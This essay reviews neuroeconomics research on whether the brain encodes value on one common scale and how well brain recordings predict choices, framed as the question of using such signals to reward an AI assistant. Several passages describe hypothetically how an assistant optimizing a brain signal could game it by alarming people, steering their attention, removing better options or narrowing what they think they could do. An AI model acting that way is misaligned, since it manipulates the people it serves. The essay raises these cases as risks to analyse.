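Some experiments test several kinds of goods on the same people. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024), a review, describes one by Chib and colleagues in which activity in a single region of the vmPFC tracked how much participants valued money, trinkets and snacks. In *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* (Motoki, Sugiura and Kawashima, 2019), 27 people bid on books that others had rated as either fun or useful, and bids for both kinds correlated with activity in the ventral striatum.

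Overlap like this is weaker evidence for a single scale than it looks. One point in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, and some of them could track the value of snacks while others track the value of trinkets. Activity at that point would then rise with the value of either, even if the brain never put the two on one scale.

A harder test is to train a decoder on one category of item and apply it to another. Researchers record the pattern of activity across many points in the brain while people look at snacks, and train a decoder to estimate value from that pattern. They then test the decoder on patterns recorded while the same people look at trinkets. If the brain uses unrelated codes for the two categories, the decoder should do no better than guessing. If it does better, some part of the pattern changes with value in the same way for both.

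*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (Zhang, Fanning and colleagues, 2017) cites two earlier studies in which this kind of decoding worked in the vmPFC. One of them also found separate parts of the vmPFC and OFC where the value code was specific to one category of reward. So the brain seems to have both shared and category-specific value codes, and a decoder could learn either.

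Even a decoder that transfers from one category to another can get the exchange rate between them wrong. Suppose the signal rises by 2 units for every dollar a snack is worth and by 1 unit for every dollar a trinket is worth. A decoder trained on snacks would rank the trinkets correctly among themselves, but it would value an $8 trinket at $4 and rank it below a $5 snack. It would still pass an experiment that only tests whether it can tell better trinkets from worse ones. An assistant deciding whether to suggest a film or a walk needs the exchange rate between them.

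The widest transfer so far comes from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies above the vmPFC and outside the usual pair of regions. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* (Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues, 2019) reports two tasks done in the scanner. In one, 20 people chose between less money soon and more money later. In the other, 21 people chose between smaller, likelier prizes and larger, less likely ones. Both groups chose for themselves in some blocks and for someone else in others. The researchers decoded relative value, the difference in value between the chosen and rejected options. Of the medial prefrontal regions they tested, only the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex had a code that carried over from one task to the other and from self to other.

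This is weaker support for the common-currency view than it first appears, because the decoder may have picked up how easy each choice was. Choices are easier when the gap in value is wide, and the participants did answer those faster. Both tasks also involved only money. A code that is the same for self and other would also be hard to use as a target, since an assistant reading it could not tell whether a viewer wanted a film herself or thought her husband would.

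### Value or mere importance

Large rewards are valuable, and they also attract attention. Salience is how much something matters to a person, whether it is good or bad. Both earlier decoding studies used only rewards, so value and salience rose together. A signal that tracked salience would be a bad target because an assistant could raise it by alarming people.

Bartra and colleagues found that activity in parts of the striatum and in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the frontal lobe, tends to increase with larger rewards and also with larger penalties. They were much less sure how the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) responds to bad outcomes. Only ten of their studies reported any region where activity rose as a penalty got smaller, and they could not rule out that the vmPFC signal rises with rewards but stays flat for losses. An AI system maximizing a signal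 that stays flat for losses would have no reason to prefer a minor harm to a serious one.

Zhang, Fanning and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. Their 18 participants saw shapes that warned of a possible gain of money, loss of money, pleasant face or electric shock to the ankle, each at four strengths. Participants rated every shape from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). The rating itself was the measure of value, and salience was its squared distance from the neutral point:

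salience = (rating − 5)²

A shock rated 1 and a prize rated 9 both have a salience of 16, though their values are at opposite ends of the scale. Activity in the vmPFC followed value and showed no reliable link to salience, while activity in the ventral striatum followed both. On this evidence, the vmPFC is the safer source for B, because striatal activity is not a simple measure of reward.

The vmPFC result has some weaknesses. It came from testing a region that the researchers had picked in advance from Bartra's map. When they searched the whole brain, the value signals they found were in the OFC and the parietal cortex. And 18 people are too few to settle whether vmPFC activity tracks the severity of a shock as well as it tracks the size of a prize.

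The experiment also showed why a decoder might fail to measure value. Average activity in the vmPFC followed value across categories of outcome, as a common currency should, but the finer pattern in the same tissue also revealed which category the person was expecting. Zhang, Fanning and colleagues think the brain keeps the two together because it needs both. How much someone values an ice cream, for example, depends on how hungry she is, so it helps for the brain to register that ice cream is food. But if people in the training data usually like faces more than shocks, a decoder can score well by recognizing faces, without measuring how much anyone likes a particular face.

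In a recent review, *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Rolls (2025) accepts much of this evidence but rejects the common currency. He argues that the OFC represents each specific reward on the same scale, with "no conversion to a common currency". Food and money, for example, would keep separate signals of comparable size, and the vmPFC would choose between them. This fits the juice neurons quite well, since each offer value cell tracks the value of only one juice. A person with such a brain could still make consistent choices, but her OFC would contain many value signals and no total for B to copy. A developer who wanted one number would have to decide how to weight the signals and then add them up.

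### Whether the signal drives choice

All the evidence so far is correlational. A signal could pass the first three tests and still be a by-product, like engine noise, which rises with speed but doesn't turn the wheels. To find out whether the signal drives choices, researchers have to change the brain activity and see whether the choices change.

In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues did this in monkeys by stimulating the OFC while the animals chose between juices. According to their university, Washington University in St. Louis, changing the neurons' activity changed how appealing the monkeys found each juice, which changed their choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) extended the claim from assigning values to comparing them. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal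 cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019), a different laboratory showed monkeys two options one after the other. When the second appeared, many OFC neurons encoded the difference in value between the two, which the monkeys needed in order to choose.

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) has given conflicting results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to silence the lateral OFC while mice chose between juices. The mice became much less consistent, and the exchange rate between the juices changed erratically. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the medial OFC of rats choosing between flavoured food pellets. Neither the exchange rate between pellets nor the rats' consistency changed.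 The same group had already silenced the lateral OFC in rats and also found no effect on choice.

A null result like this is only as strong as the evidence that the silencing worked. One of the paper's reviewers raised this point, and the researchers reasonably replied that silencing the medial OFC did make the rats give up slightly sooner on a task in which each reward takes more lever presses than the last. They also found no effect on choice early, midway or late in the eight weeks of testing.

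Another reviewer suggested that the rats had too much practice. In earlier work on monkeys and people, the medial OFC mattered when the options were new or kept changing, and a rat that has compared the same pellets many times may be able to choose out of habit. This is plausible, and would mean that the value signal matters most for unfamiliar choices. But Kuwabara's mice presumably had plenty of practice too, and silencing their lateral orbital cortex badly disrupted their choices. The species, the exact area or the details of the task could also explain the difference. Padoa-Schioppa is an author of both the mouse experiment and the monkey stimulation experiment, so more tests by other groups would be especially useful.

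The best evidence that OFC activity is part of how an animal values things is that stimulating the OFC made a juice more or less attractive without changing the juice. If a signal helps determine what people choose, an AI system that learns to raise it may change what they want instead of giving them more of what they already want.

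## The case that the brain has no such scale

Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) can change which juice a monkey picks, but the stimulated neurons might encode only a preference between the two juices, not how much each is worth. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that neuroscientists have assumed the brain computes values when they should have tested whether it does. They define value as a number that an option has regardless of the alternatives, on a scale that covers every kind of good and measures how much better one option is than another. They accept that people may work out such numbers when they have to, but doubt that people normally choose this way. Shoppers will spend minutes choosing a brand of tuna to save a few cents, although their time is worth far more. This mistake should be easy to avoid if the brain put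 time and money on one scale.

### Value and preference

Choices, bids and ratings all reflect more than an item's worth. Someone may press the same button out of habit, or pick the snack she happened to look at longest. A researcher could count these influences as part of value, for example by saying that an apple is worth less just after an orange, but a value that shifts with every recent event to fit every choice would add nothing to an explanation based on those events alone.

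People also give different values when asked in different ways. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked, instead of looking up a stored value. On this view, a person who gives the same answer twice has probably repeated a similar process.

Hayden and Niv think more precise measurement wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a researcher finds neurons whose firing perfectly matches a person's apparent values. To show that the neurons encode value and not preference, she needs a case where the two differ. Psychologists can make people choose an item more often just by directing their attention to it, without changing the item. If the neurons' firing changes with the choices, they track preference. If it doesn't, they might track value, but the researcher can't check this without a way to measure the item's worth that doesn't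 rely on choices. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem" because there is no outside reference point. They cite evidence that activity in valuation regions does change when researchers alter preferences in this way.

An economist might reply that the item really has become worth more to the person, since she now chooses it. This is consistent, but it makes value a poor target, because an assistant could raise the "value" of a video by drawing the viewer's attention to it often enough.

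### Signals that resemble value

Researchers calculate values from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value. This includes attention, arousal, surprise and the effort an animal puts into a movement. They can control for some of these, but not for attention that shifts without eye movement.

Bee swarms show how a signal can follow value without measuring it. Possible hive sites differ in about 20 ways, such as size and exposure to wind. A scout typically samples three or four of them, and not very accurately, before she signals to the swarm how good the site seemed. Scouts from different sites then compete for followers, and most of the decision comes from this recruitment. Someone recording the scouts would find a signal that rises with a site's overall value and helps predict the swarm's choice, even though no bee has worked out that value.

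Experiments with few options can also make neurons seem to track value when they don't. Suppose some neurons respond to the identity of three juices, with strengths unrelated to value. The three responses can fall in six orders, one of which matches the monkey's ranking and one of which reverses it, so about a third of these neurons would seem to track value by chance. This is a less likely explanation for the juice experiments in the previous section, where each juice came in several amounts and firing rose steadily with value. But Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, consider even varying two features a fairly weak test, because long training may change how neurons respond to a narrow set of rewards. They think the OFC maps the structure of a task, and that value is only one part of that map. In one of their experiments,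 rats followed two sequences of odours that offered identical rewards at every step. OFC neurons still distinguished the sequences, even at steps where the odours were also the same.

Many responses also depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that other neurons responded more consistently, as the previous section described, but they think most findings point to a relative code. Showing the options one at a time doesn't remove the dependence, because the response to the second option then reflects the difference between the two. In the standard theory, the brain chooses by comparing values, so a signal that already depends on a comparison can't supply those values.

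### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

If animals don't compare values, they need another way to choose well. Hayden and Niv suggest direct policy learning, in which an agent learns how strongly to favour each action without learning what the action is worth. A well-known version is the actor-critic model. The critic learns to predict how much reward the situation as a whole will bring. The actor keeps a weight for each action, which it raises when the action brings more reward than the critic predicted and lowers when the action brings less.

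Suppose four levers deliver different amounts of juice:

| Lever | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops of juice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction error early on | −1.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Possible weight midway | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Possible final weight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At first the agent tries every lever equally often, so the critic learns to predict the average of 2.25 drops. A and B yield less than this, so their weights fall, while C and D yield more, so theirs rise. If C's weight gets slightly ahead of D's by chance, the agent presses C more often, which raises C's weight further, and eventually the agent may press only C.

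It now earns as much juice as possible, but nobody could work out the payoffs from its weights, because D is as good as C but has the same weight as A, the worst lever. A researcher could still easily mistake the weights for values, because they correlate with the payoffs at 0.67 midway and 0.52 at the end.

Some human behaviour fits this model. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. They tended to choose the one that sometimes lost, presumably because they had learned to favour it over the other option in its pair. This result counts against a scale that stays fixed from one context to the next, but it doesn't show that people store no values, because a brain that stored values relative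 to each pair would make the same mistake.

The actor-critic model also doesn't eliminate values completely, because the critic still stores the value of the situation. Rewards as different as juice and companionship must be converted into a single number before the agent can learn from both. Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning assumes a common currency in this sense, but they reply that its rewards don't have to be consistent in the way economists require, and that some algorithms need only judgments relative to the current options.

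Brains may well use both methods. Silencing the lateral OFC did not affect how trained rats chose between familiar food pellets. But Zhou and colleagues report that it disrupted the shift in choices that normally occurs when rats are fed one kind of pellet before the test. The rats could apparently repeat what they had learned without the OFC, but needed it to adjust when a food's value to them changed.

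### The additivity test

Hayden and Niv describe the relativity problem as insurmountable, but they also propose an experiment that would partly get around it. On a true scale of amounts, values should add up. Suppose a monkey has learned that certain pictures each predict 0.1 ml of juice and that another predicts 0.2 ml. The experimenter then shows him two of the 0.1 ml pictures together for the first time. If his OFC neurons encode value, the pair should evoke about the same response as the 0.2 ml picture, whereas there is no reason to expect a match if they encode the identity of the pictures. The evidence would be stronger if the response stayed the same after attention training had changed the monkey's preferences.

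In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test, and nobody appears to have run it in exactly that form since. The closest attempt is *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, in which 14 people bid on single items and on pairs, including pairs of the same item. In the scanner, they then chose between each item or pair and a sum of money. The bids themselves did not add up:

bid for a pair = 0.83 + 0.73 × (bid for one item) + 0.73 × (bid for the other)

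By this formula, two items worth $5 each were worth about $8.13 together. Two copies of the same $5 item were worth less, about $7.08, as expected if a second phone charger is less useful than the first. So if a brain signal tracks value, the response to a pair should not equal the sum of the responses to its items either. A fairer test is whether a pair evokes the same response as a single item that the person values equally.

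The evidence is mixed. The researchers found no region that handled only single items or only pairs. Decoders trained on single items also predicted the value of pairs in many prefrontal regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). But the researchers scored the decoders by correlation, which can be high even when the predicted values are on the wrong scale.

When researchers tested the scale directly, they found that it changed. Activity in the vmPFC tracked a bid's size relative to other bids of the same type more closely than its size in dollars. Bids averaged $3.34 for single foods (standard deviation $3.30) and $5.96 for pairs (standard deviation $4.44). A $4 bid is therefore 0.2 standard deviations above average for a single food but 0.44 below average for a pair. A signal scaled this way would be higher for the single food, even though people would pay the same for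 either. Single foods and pairs appeared in random order, so the brain must have adjusted almost immediately.

Zyuzin, Combs and colleagues (2022) also studied bundles in *The neural correlates of value representation*. They scanned people choosing single snacks, doubled snacks and mixed pairs, and found that the left vmPFC tracked value in all three cases. But many of the bundles contained snacks that never appeared alone, so the researchers couldn't compare the value of a bundle with the values of its parts.

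*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019) describes monkey OFC neurons that responded equally to different mixtures of two juices if the monkey liked the mixtures equally. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that these signals changed in line with the animals' preferences as they tired of one juice more than the other. That is hard to explain if the neurons only identify what is on offer. These findings show that the brain can combine two amounts into one signal, but not that the signal adds up as Hayden and Niv require.

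### Choosing between things that share no standard

Two juices are easy to trade off because they serve much the same purpose. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that trade-offs break down when the purposes differ. They call the standard someone applies in a particular choice a "covering value" and deny that there is a universal standard above all the others.

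In Walasek and Brown's example, a university must choose between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The h-index measures how much other researchers cite a candidate's work. The choice is easy if only research or only teaching matters. If both matter, the committee has to decide whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. They think this question has no answer, because research value and teaching value are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both.

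People can still make trade-offs within one covering value. Suppose extraversion and conscientiousness both improve teaching, but extraversion improves it more. A very extraverted candidate could then make up for being slightly disorganized. Conscientiousness might matter more for research, so the two traits would need different weights. A model with a single set of weights can't be right for both teaching and research.

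Walasek and Brown think the absence of a universal scale would explain a lot, though they don't claim to prove that there isn't one. For instance, the amount people will pay to relieve pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. In experiments where people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, some participants could answer that they "cannot compare" the two, and they did so almost 20 percent of the time. However, people might also give that answer because they can't be bothered to work out a difficult trade-off.

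When several covering values matter at once, a person can still rank the options on each one. Knowing more than the ranks wouldn't help, since there is no way to combine the amounts. Walasek and Brown point out that this puts her in the situation covered by a famous theorem about voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. He proved that no method can do all of the following:

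- produce a consistent ranking whatever the voters prefer
- rank one option above another whenever every voter does
- rank any two options without being influenced by the others
- prevent any single voter from always deciding the result

Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to one person, with the qualities she cares about as the voters. Suppose she ranks three apartments from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

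| | Rank on location | Rank on rent | Rank on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size. Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent. But Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. If a renter prefers whichever apartment is better on two of the three attributes, her preferences form a circle. No set of values can reproduce these preferences, because Apartment 1 would have to be worth more than itself.

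In another of their examples, a renter ranks three apartments on seven qualities and adds up the ranks, so the lowest total is best. Apartment 1 comes first with 13 points, Apartment 2 gets 14 and Apartment 3 gets 15. Then someone else rents Apartment 2. When she ranks the remaining two against each other, Apartment 3 is better on four of the seven qualities and becomes her favourite. Losing an apartment she wasn't going to choose has reversed her preference between the other two.

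The theorem describes what follows if values are incommensurable, not whether they are. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that the paradoxes can disappear if people have more information than ranks, or if their preferences have a suitable shape. Another solution is to let one quality be the dictator, which is much less objectionable for a person than for a society. A renter who always compares rent first, and considers other qualities only to break ties, will never have circular preferences.

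The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that people make some of these trade-offs easily. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that simple rules, such as ignoring very small risks, can also produce sensible choices like this one. But she would presumably refuse the treatment if the risk were high enough, and would accept more risk for a worse infection, which makes such a flexible rule hard to distinguish from a trade-off.

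### Replies from the defenders of value

An agent with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 can pick a lever, but it can't report how much it likes any of them. People can rate an item on its own, which is a problem for the view that the brain stores only preferences. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, note that OFC activity tracks such ratings, and argue that rating an item requires an absolute position on a scale.

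That doesn't quite follow, because people could produce ratings from ranks. In a model that Walasek and Brown favour, someone asked how satisfied she is with her pay recalls a few other people's pay. If two of them earn less and six earn more, she rates her own at 2 out of 8, or 0.25. Her rating looks like a point on a fixed scale, but it would change if different people came to mind.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau explain more convincingly why some OFC neurons fire more as value rises while others fire less. They simulated a network that computes an item's value from its features. When they set the network's total activity to correlate with value as weakly as it does in human recordings, between 50 and 66 percent of its units correlated positively with value. In recordings from monkeys, the figure was 54 percent. So we would expect a network that computes value to contain both kinds of neuron,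 although finding both doesn't rule out other explanations.

In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) tested a formal requirement for a value scale. Suppose a monkey prefers 0.6 ml of juice to 0.4 ml, and 0.4 ml to 0.05 ml. Now offer him a choice between 0.4 ml for certain and a gamble that yields either 0.6 ml or 0.05 ml. The continuity axiom requires that he be indifferent between the two at some probability of getting 0.6 ml. If that probability is 0.7, then by the standard theory the value of 0.4 ml lies 70 percent of the way from the value of 0.05 ml to that of 0.6 ml. This makes it possible to measure amounts of value, not just their order. The axiom would fail if one reward were infinitely better than another.

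Both monkeys' choices met this requirement. Neurons in the amygdala also responded equally to combinations of reward probability and amount that the monkeys liked equally. But the study tested only one kind of reward and only two monkeys, which had 18 and 24 months of training. People and animals violate another axiom of the theory, called independence, which governs how probabilities and amounts combine.

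These replies make it hard to believe that the brain never combines different quantities into one number. But they do little to challenge Walasek and Brown, who expect trade-offs between rewards that serve the same purpose. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (2021), a human version of the bundle experiments, has the same limitation, since both parts of every bundle were milkshakes. The pairs of snacks and household goods in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* are a better test. People had no trouble bidding on them, but the scale of the brain signal changed with the context.

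### How the alternatives change the signal

Neurons can fire only so fast, so the brain has to fit both small and large values into a limited range. One way to do this is divisive normalization, in which the response to an option depends on everything else on offer:

response = K × v / (σ + sum of the values on offer)

Here v is the option's value, K sets the maximum response, and σ determines how quickly responses approach that maximum. If K is 100 and σ is 10, a video worth 10 produces a response of 100 × 10 / (10 + 10) = 50 when offered alone. When offered beside a video worth 20, it produces a response of 100 × 10 / (10 + 30) = 25.

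An assistant optimizing for a higher signal can therefore double the response to the video worth 10 by removing the better one. To get the same increase by improving the video, it would have to make it worth 30. The assistant may even get a higher signal by offering the viewer something worse. The response is about 44 if she picks a video worth 20 from a menu that also includes one worth 15, but 50 if she gets only the video worth 10.

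Divisive normalization best explained how people bid on bundles, but the brain data couldn't distinguish it from range normalization, the kind of adjustment that offer value cells make in the juice experiments. Range normalization would leave a similar loophole, because removing the best videos would narrow the range and raise the response to the rest.

A decoder could in principle undo divisive normalization if it had the response to every option. The total value on offer is σT / (K − T), where T is the sum of the responses. In the example with two videos, T is 25 + 50 = 75, which correctly gives a total value of 30. But if noise raises T to 80, the estimate rises to 40, so a 7 percent error in the recording becomes a 33 percent error in the value. The decoder would also need a list of the alternatives the viewer had in mind, including going to bed.

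### What an optimizer would need

Normalization does not matter much within a single choice, because dividing every option's value by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A relative signal can therefore predict choices well. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* (2023) reports that decoders using as few as 10 orbitofrontal neurons predicted monkeys' choices between bundles with 80 percent accuracy.

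Training an AI system requires more than this, because developers average its scores over many different situations. Suppose one person asks an assistant which starter to order and another asks which house to buy. If each signal adjusts to its own set of options, an excellent starter and an excellent house could both score one standard deviation above average, and the assistant would receive the same reward for improving a meal as for improving where someone lives. With 50 questions about food for every one about housing, training could raise the average score by making the assistant slightly better at choosing starters and much worse at choosing houses.

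The problem is worse for whole lives, or for policies that affect millions of people. Nobody can sample two careers in a scanner the way a monkey samples two juices. A person can imagine them, but her brain's response to each may depend on the other careers she has in mind and on whether she is thinking about money, friendship or pride. An AI assistant could raise her response to a career by narrowing her idea of what else she might do.

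Developers could correct for some of this by asking people how much different decisions matter and weighting the signals accordingly. The scale would then come mostly from people's answers, and the recordings would add detail within each kind of decision. If Walasek and Brown are right, some of those questions have no single answer, so developers would need separate signals for separate purposes and a rule for when the signals conflict.

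## How well brain recordings predict choices

A brain signal that can't be used to compare the value of a starter with that of a house might still help an AI system predict which starter someone will order. Researchers have tested such predictions for individual shoppers, for whole markets and, more recently, for people judging the output of AI systems. The predictions are usually more accurate than guessing, but developers who already collect ratings need to know how much a recording adds to those ratings.

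### What to compare a decoder with

Suppose a viewer accepts 70 percent of the films an assistant suggests. Always guessing "yes" would be right 70 percent of the time, so a brain decoder that is right 75 percent of the time improves on that guess by five percentage points. If her past ratings alone predict her answers 85 percent of the time, and ratings and brain data together reach 86 percent, the brain data adds one percentage point to what the ratings already predict.

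An objective like Donoso's depends on this gain over the best prediction without brain data. The score already includes the ratings, so the brain signal B can improve it only by adding information the ratings lack. Other uses can work with less accurate predictions. In the public-goods experiment, a decoder barely better than guessing was enough because it only had to make lying expensive.

Researchers also have to measure the gain on choices they didn't use to build the model, because adding inputs almost always improves a model's fit to the data it was built on, even if the inputs are random numbers.

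### Predicting what one person will buy

Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, scanned 26 people while they shopped. In each trial, participants saw a product for four seconds, then its price for four seconds, and then had four seconds to decide whether to buy it. They bought about 30 percent of the 80 products. Activity in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and the medial prefrontal cortex was higher before purchases, while activity in the right insula was higher before refusals.

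Activity in these three regions predicted decisions with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test presumably used equal numbers of purchases and refusals, since otherwise always guessing "no" would be right 70 percent of the time.

The researchers also asked participants how much they liked each product and what they would have paid for it. They then compared how well three models fitted the decisions, using a measure called pseudo-R², which is higher for a better fit and cannot exceed 1:

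| Information in the model | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.528 |
| Brain activity | 0.105 |
| Both | 0.533 |

The brain data improved the fit by 0.005, a tiny but statistically reliable amount, so the recordings did contain some information that the self-reports lacked. This comparison may slightly understate how much the brain data adds, because participants gave their self-reports after the scan and may have adjusted them to match what they had bought.

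Predicting that people will repeat their earlier choices is simpler and does better still. Participants saw the products twice. In the second round, they bought 87 percent of the products they had bought in the first and turned down 95 percent of those they had refused, so this prediction would have been right about 93 percent of the time. An assistant could often do well by remembering what someone chose before, so brain data would be most useful for things they have never seen.

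### Preferences when nobody is choosing

A person watching videos is mostly not making decisions, so a decoder for an AI system should work on recordings of people who are just looking. Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Choice from non-choice*. They first located each person's valuation regions by having them decide whether to play lotteries. The participants then looked at DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries in the scanner, and afterwards chose between every possible pair. Activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex during viewing predicted the later choices.

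*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) points out a weakness in this design. Every few trials, Levy's participants had to decide whether to buy the same goods, so they may have been considering purchases the whole time.

Smith and colleagues didn't tell participants that they would be choosing between snacks until after the scan. During the scan, participants saw 100 snacks three times each. Afterward, they chose one snack from each of 50 pairs. A model predicted each choice from the difference between the brain's responses to the two snacks at about 45,000 points. The researchers trained it on 48 of a person's choices, predicted the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50.

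Each snack appeared in only one pair. If a woman always picks pretzels, and pretzels appear in both the training and test pairs, a decoder can learn to recognize the sight of pretzels and predict that she will choose them, without measuring how much she wants them. The researchers excluded the first ten participants from this analysis because their pairs had repeated snacks, leaving 17.

The model worked for just over half of the participants, predicting their choices correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its predicted probabilities were also fairly reliable. When the predicted chance of a choice rose by 10 percentage points, people made that choice about 8 points more often. For everyone else, accuracy was below 60 percent and not detectably better than guessing.

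The 68 percent is therefore an average over only the people for whom the method succeeded. If it worked for nine of the 17 and averaged 55 percent for the rest, the average for the whole group would be about 62 percent. The participants also knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the snacks, which gave them a good reason to think about how much they liked each one, so their viewing wasn't entirely passive.

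Smith and colleagues showed that brain activity reflects people's preferences when they aren't making a choice. Participants also rated every snack, but the researchers left it to later work to test whether brain data improved on those ratings.

Accuracy fell when the model could use only the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). fMRI signals from these regions are noisy. Attention and arousal tend to rise with value and affect many other parts of the brain, so activity in those parts also helps a decoder predict choices. But using it makes the decoder a worse target for optimization, because the decoder would also reward whatever attracts attention.

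### Why averages are easier to predict

Some of these errors come from the instrument. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) studies how measurement error limits the prediction of choices from neural value signals. Suppose two snacks are worth $3 and $2 to someone, and a decoder's estimate of each is typically off by $1.50 (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is 1.50 × √2, or about $2.12, which is more than twice the real difference. If they are also normally distributed, the decoder will rank the snacks correctly only about 68 percent of the time.

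Suppose 25 people all value the two snacks this way. Averaging their recordings divides the typical error by √25, to $0.30 per snack, and the decoder then ranks the snacks correctly 99 percent of the time.

Smith and colleagues predicted a group's average liking for new snacks more accurately than they predicted individuals' liking, even though the group included the people for whom individual prediction had failed. A model trained on one group also predicted another group's average liking for new snacks with moderate success.

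### Forecasting a market

In neuroforecasting, researchers scan a few dozen people and use their average response to predict how a much larger population will behave. Varga, Tusche and colleagues (2021) review this work in *Predicting Sales of New Consumer Packaged Products*. In an early example, Berns and Moore (2012) scanned 27 people listening to 120 unfamiliar songs. Three years later, they had sales figures for 87 of the songs. Activity in the ventral striatum predicted sales, but the listeners' ratings were not significantly related to sales.

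Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned groups of 30 and 35 people as they decided whether to fund projects from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website where many people each contribute money to a project. They then compared the recordings with the projects' actual results. Varga and colleagues list this study among those in which brain activity forecast a market better than the participants' own behaviour did.

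But these comparisons use a weak baseline. A record company would forecast sales using the singer's fame and its planned spending on promotion, not just how much 27 people said they liked the song. Varga and colleagues note that nearly all the earlier studies compared brain data only with other data from a few people in a laboratory.

### How a few brains can predict a crowd better than a few choices

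A group's brain activity could forecast a market when its choices can't, even though that activity helps produce the choices. One explanation is that a choice combines an early emotional response, which people largely share, with personal considerations. Someone may enjoy a song but not buy it because she is short of money or her brother plays it all day. If striatal activity mostly reflects the shared response, it leaves out personal details that don't matter to the market.

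In a simple model, a song's appeal to a person is s + p, where s is its appeal to people in general and p is the part specific to that person. Across songs, s has a standard deviation of 1 and p has a standard deviation of 5. Ratings measure s + p exactly. The brain signal measures s with an error whose standard deviation is 2.5. Sales depend only on s, because the personal parts cancel out over millions of people.

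| | Correlation with one person's own liking | Correlation with sales, averaging 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Brain signal | 0.07 | 0.89 |

Averaging 25 ratings leaves personal variation with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the differences the forecaster is trying to detect, while averaging 25 brain signals leaves an error of only 0.5. The brain signal therefore forecasts the market better, although it is almost useless for predicting what any one listener likes.

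If this explanation is right, success in neuroforecasting is poor evidence that brain recordings would help a personal assistant. Forecasters want a signal that leaves out what is particular to each person, but subjective value is what something is worth to one person, including any worth that depends on her relationships, such as the one with her brother.

Some evidence fits this account. According to *Neural mechanisms of credit card spending*, striatal activity predicts purchases early on but no longer does by the moment of decision, while vmPFC activity predicts them from the time the price appears. Varga and colleagues found that vmPFC activity tracked their participants' own purchase decisions but did not predict sales. They conclude that the vmPFC is probably less suited to predicting what other people buy, and cite then-unpublished work by Genevsky, Tong and Knutson for the same conclusion.

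### A test with a better baseline

Varga and colleagues worked with a large German food retailer. They built a model from the sales of 34 products and used it to predict the sales of 17 products launched later. Besides brain scans, they had data on prices and promotions, a survey of a representative sample of the retailer's customers, and real purchase decisions that the participants made in the scanner. The table shows how far the forecasts were off on average, as a percentage of actual sales.

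| Information used | Average error for new products |
|---|---|
| Average sales of earlier products | 84% |
| Purchase decisions in the scanner | 82% |
| Customer survey | 81% |
| Price, promotions and product type | 69% |
| Brain activity | 60% |
| Everything except brain activity | 61% |
| Everything | 51% |

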